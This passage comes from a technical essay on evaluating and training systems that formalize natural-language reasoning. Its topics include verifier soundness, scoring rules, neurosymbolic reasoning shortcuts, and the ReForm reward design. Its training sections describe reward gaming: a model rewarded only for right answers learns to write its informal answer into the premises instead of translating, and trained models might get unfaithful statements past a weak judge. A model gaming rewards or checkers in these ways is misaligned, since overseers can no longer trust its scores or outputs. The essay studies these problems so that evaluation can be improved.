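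One example policy sets admission fees for a park. A senior with $35.40 asks about visiting in the low season, and the chatbot replies that this is not enough. The ordinary senior price is $35.75 with tax, but under the policy, visitors can also buy credits at a discount, and a visitor who uses 15 of them pays $35.34. The service reports that the chatbot's answer could be true or false, and gives both cases. An and colleagues asked two Claude models to judge the answer, and both accepted it.

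An and colleagues define soundness as one minus the share of all decisions in which the service approves an incorrect answer. On 1,689 decisions, with rules that nobody had reviewed, soundness was 99.4%. The service approved 169 of the 1,131 correct answers (14.9%) and 10 of the 558 others. A service that approved nothing would have a soundness of 100%, so soundness means little without the approval rate for correct answers. A user who sees an approval needs to know how often approvals are wrong, which here was 10 times out of 179 (5.6%).

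Much of the service's caution comes from requiring three matching translations. With a single translation, it approved 27 incorrect answers and 317 correct ones. The stricter rule avoided 17 wrong approvals but lost 148 right ones, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong approval does more than 8.7 times as much harm as a right one does good. That may well be true for an airline that has to honor a mistaken promise, but not for most homework helpers.

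In a case study of an airline's refund policy, human review raised soundness from 96.8% to 100% and the share of correct answers approved from 25% to 45.5%. The study covers only 62 decisions, so the Wilson interval for the rate of wrong approvals still extends to 5.8%. About two-thirds of the test cases were also available during the review.

The review took several hours and found an error that is easy to miss when testing a single question. The policy first denies a refund to anyone whose flight operated without them, and only later makes an exception for passengers who were denied boarding. The translation made both passages unconditional rules, which contradict each other for these passengers. Correcting the first rule helps with every later question that involves it.

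Reused rules also have to meet a higher standard, because a mistake like E1's in a permanent rulebook will eventually cause a wrong answer. Reviewers should check every rule against its sentence, including rules that no current test uses. The translations of individual answers remain unreviewed, and the soundness figure doesn't show how many approvals were right for the wrong reason.

### Scores that reverse a ranking

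A benchmark that counts only right answers discourages developers from withholding answers. An answer with a 40% chance of being right adds 0.4 points on average, and a withheld answer adds none. Refusing vacuous proofs lowered the ProverQA score by 1.5 points for this reason.

Subtracting c points for each wrong answer can remove the incentive to serve answers from formalizations known to be unfaithful. If such a formalization gives the right answer with probability g, serving its answer earns g − (1 − g)c points on average, so withholding it is better once c exceeds g/(1 − g). With g = 0.40, the threshold is 0.67. But an unfaithful formalization that happens to give the right answer still earns the full point.

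One could also report accuracy among faithful formalizations only. This removes the lucky answers but hardly distinguishes between systems, because a faithful formalization nearly always gives the right answer. A system that translated ten easy problems faithfully and mistranslated the rest could score 100%. The table compares two invented systems, Alder and Birch, on 1,000 problems.

| Measure | Alder | Birch |
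|---|---|---|
| Problems answered | 1,000 | 850 |
| Faithful formalizations | 600 | 750 |
| Right answers from faithful formalizations | 580 | 725 |
| Right answers from unfaithful formalizations | 240 | 35 |
| Wrong answers | 180 | 90 |
| Accuracy over all problems | 82.0% | 76.0% |
| Accuracy over answered problems | 82.0% | 89.4% |
| Accuracy among faithful formalizations | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Right and faithful, over all problems | 58.0% | 72.5% |

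Alder has higher overall accuracy, but Birch does better on answers backed by a faithful formalization. The best short report would give the figure for faithfully formalized answers, coverage, and the number of wrong answers. Someone who only wants answers could then still prefer Alder if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than two-thirds of a point.

Measuring the last row requires only a fairly small audit. If an auditor read 100 right answers from each system and found 29 spurious ones for Alder and 5 for Birch, the Wilson intervals for the last row would be 50% to 65% for Alder and 67% to 74% for Birch.

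On ContractNLI, the choice of denominator reversed a comparison between two methods using DeepSeek. Chain-of-thought answers were right 79.9% of the time. CPUNeSy scored 70.9% if withheld answers count as errors, and 88.7% on the questions it answered. Li and colleagues report both figures and the coverage, which is better than usual practice, but not how many of the right answers had faithful formalizations.

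### Rewarding right answers in training

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. If the reward is for a right answer, a spurious formalization gets the same reward as a faithful one. Training can still favor faithful translation, because unfaithful formalizations give right answers less often overall. But it does not discourage a mistake like E1's if the premise containing it never affects the verdict.

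For E3, training on right answers can teach a model to stop translating and write its informal answer into the premises instead. Suppose a model answers 90% of problems correctly by informal reasoning, but only 80% when it genuinely tries to translate them. Its average reward is then 0.90 for writing in the informal answer and 0.80 for translating.

Researchers met a milder form of this problem when they trained models to answer questions about tables by writing programs. For one of Pasupat and Liang's questions, thousands of programs gave the right answer, but most were spurious. Standard training methods reinforce each successful program in proportion to its current probability. If a spurious program starts at 10% and the correct one at 1%, the spurious one is reinforced ten times as strongly and may crowd out the correct one. In *From Language to Programs*, Guu, Pasupat and colleagues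 (2017) responded by searching more randomly and reinforcing the successful programs more evenly.

Coincidences of this kind tend not to recur on other questions, so more data helps, and the fictitious tables described earlier are an artificial source of it. More data can't help when a mistake gives the right answer every time.

### When every symbol is wrong

In some neurosymbolic systems, a neural network learns to map each image to a symbol, such as a digit, and fixed rules compute a label from the symbols. The training data usually includes the labels but not the symbols. A reasoning shortcut is a wrong mapping from images to symbols that still produces the right labels.

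Suppose the system receives two handwritten digits, each 0 or 1, and the label is their XOR, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Suppose also that the network classifies every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

| Digits in the images | Right label | Digits the network reads | Label computed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

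The network labels all four cases correctly even though it gets every symbol wrong. Since no other cases exist, more training data would not reveal the swap. The mistake appears only when someone reuses the network with another rule. For example, if the new label is 1 only when both digits are 1, the network gets two of the four cases wrong. E5 has the same structure, with F standing for "cannot fly" throughout.

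*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Teso and Passerini, 2023) counts the possible shortcuts for a task with three binary digits, where the label is 1 if the number of ones is odd. There are eight combinations of digits, four for each label. A network that reads all three images together can map each combination to any of the four with the same label. This gives 4⁸ = 65,536 ways to get every label right, only one of which is intended. Requiring the network to keep enough information to redraw the images prevents it from mapping two combinations to the same one, but still leaves 4! × 4! = 576 ways.

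In experiments reported in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023), every network trained on the three-digit task learned a shortcut, even with complete data. None did when the design made the network process each digit separately. With three digits, swapping 0 and 1 everywhere changes the label, so a network that reads every digit the same way has no shortcut left. With two digits, the swap would leave the label unchanged, so that shortcut would remain. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to such symmetries in the rules.

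Separate processing also failed when the training data was incomplete. In one task, the label was the sum of two digits, but the training set included only 16 of the 100 possible pairs. One method scored 99.3 out of 100 on the labels and 0.2 on the digits. Training on a second task with the same symbols can remove the ambiguity. In another experiment, networks trained on sums alone learned almost none of the digits, while networks trained on both sums and products scored above 98 on them.

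This also matters outside arithmetic, for example in driving. A car has to stop for a red light or a pedestrian, so a network that confuses the two still gives the right command. But if an ambulance that is allowed to ignore red lights reuses that network, it may drive at a pedestrian. On real driving scenes, a system trained only on the car's actions scored 71.4 on the actions and 39.4 on the symbols. Adding labels for the symbols raised the symbol score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2, so a benchmark that scored only the actions would rank the system with worse symbols higher.

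Later methods make shortcuts easier to manage, but none eliminates them in every case. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) compares each new image with a few labeled examples of each symbol. In the two-digit task, one labeled image of a 1 is enough to rule out the swap, provided the network classifies all images of a 1 the same way.

Another approach is to accept that shortcuts remain and try to make the system uncertain about the symbols they affect. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, explain why many current designs can't express the right kind of uncertainty. For images of a 1 and a 0, a system that can't rule out having swapped the two digits should give equal probability to the readings (1, 0) and (0, 1). Many networks estimate each digit independently, so if each digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the readings (0, 0) and (1, 1)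 also get a quarter of the probability each, though both produce the wrong label. One remedy is to train 5 to 10 networks that learn different shortcuts and average their readings. The networks disagree about the ambiguous symbols, so the user can see which ones not to trust.

### Rewarding consistency with the text

Developers of systems that translate mathematics into formal statements now directly reward agreement with the original text. *ReForm* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to write a Lean statement, critique it, and revise it until the critique identifies no further errors. The final statement earns a reward of 1 if Lean accepts it and a separate judge model rates it consistent with the original problem, and 0 otherwise. Each critique earns its own reward if another model rates it accurate. To keep the model from accumulating reward by writing many critiques, the method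 caps the total that any step can earn, including credit for later steps, at the value of a single reward.

The table gives the percentage of statements that a language model scored as consistent. It covers the smaller version of ReForm, which has 8 billion parameters, and versions trained without some of its parts.

| Training | miniF2F | ProofNet | PutnamBench | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
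| Single attempt, no revision | 82.7 | 59.1 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| Revision, no reinforcement learning | 85.2 | 62.3 | 49.4 | 30.0 |
| Reward for the final statement only | 87.7 | 65.6 | 52.1 | 40.0 |
| Rewards for the statement and critiques | 87.7 | 65.6 | 57.3 | 46.7 |

The reward for the final statement added about three points on the first three benchmarks. The reward for critiques made no difference on miniF2F and ProofNet but added five points on PutnamBench, which has 644 harder problems. AIME has only 30 problems, so its larger gains come from a few statements. Revision itself contributed as much as either reward on most benchmarks.

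Chen and colleagues didn't train a version that was rewarded whenever Lean accepted the statement, so we don't know how much of the gain comes from the consistency condition. The condition is still worth including, because rewarding acceptance alone would have counted more than two-thirds of one earlier translator's failures as successes. That translator, Goedel-V1-32B-Workbook, wrote statements that Lean accepted for 70% of the AIME problems, but only 3.3% were also consistent with the problem.

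The judge used in training was 79.1% accurate on 859 statements that experts had labeled, and its other scores imply that it accepted about a third of the unfaithful statements and 87% of the faithful ones. Even a judge this weak could reverse the incentive to write E3. If the reward required both a right answer and the judge's approval, the average reward would be about 0.90 × ⅓ = 0.30 for writing in the informal answer and about 0.80 × 0.87 = 0.70 for translating.

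This assumes that the judge catches E3 as often as it catches other mistakes. A mistake that it always misses would keep its full reward of 0.90, and training would favor that mistake. This is a real risk, because a judge missed DeepSeek-R1's restatement of the theorem in Case 177, so developers need people to read some of the trained model's output. When people checked the smaller ReForm model, they accepted 86.1% of its statements on miniF2F and 69.4% on ProofNet, close to the automatic scores of 87.7% and 65.6%. On those two benchmarks, the model had not learned to get many wrong statements past the automatic scorer.
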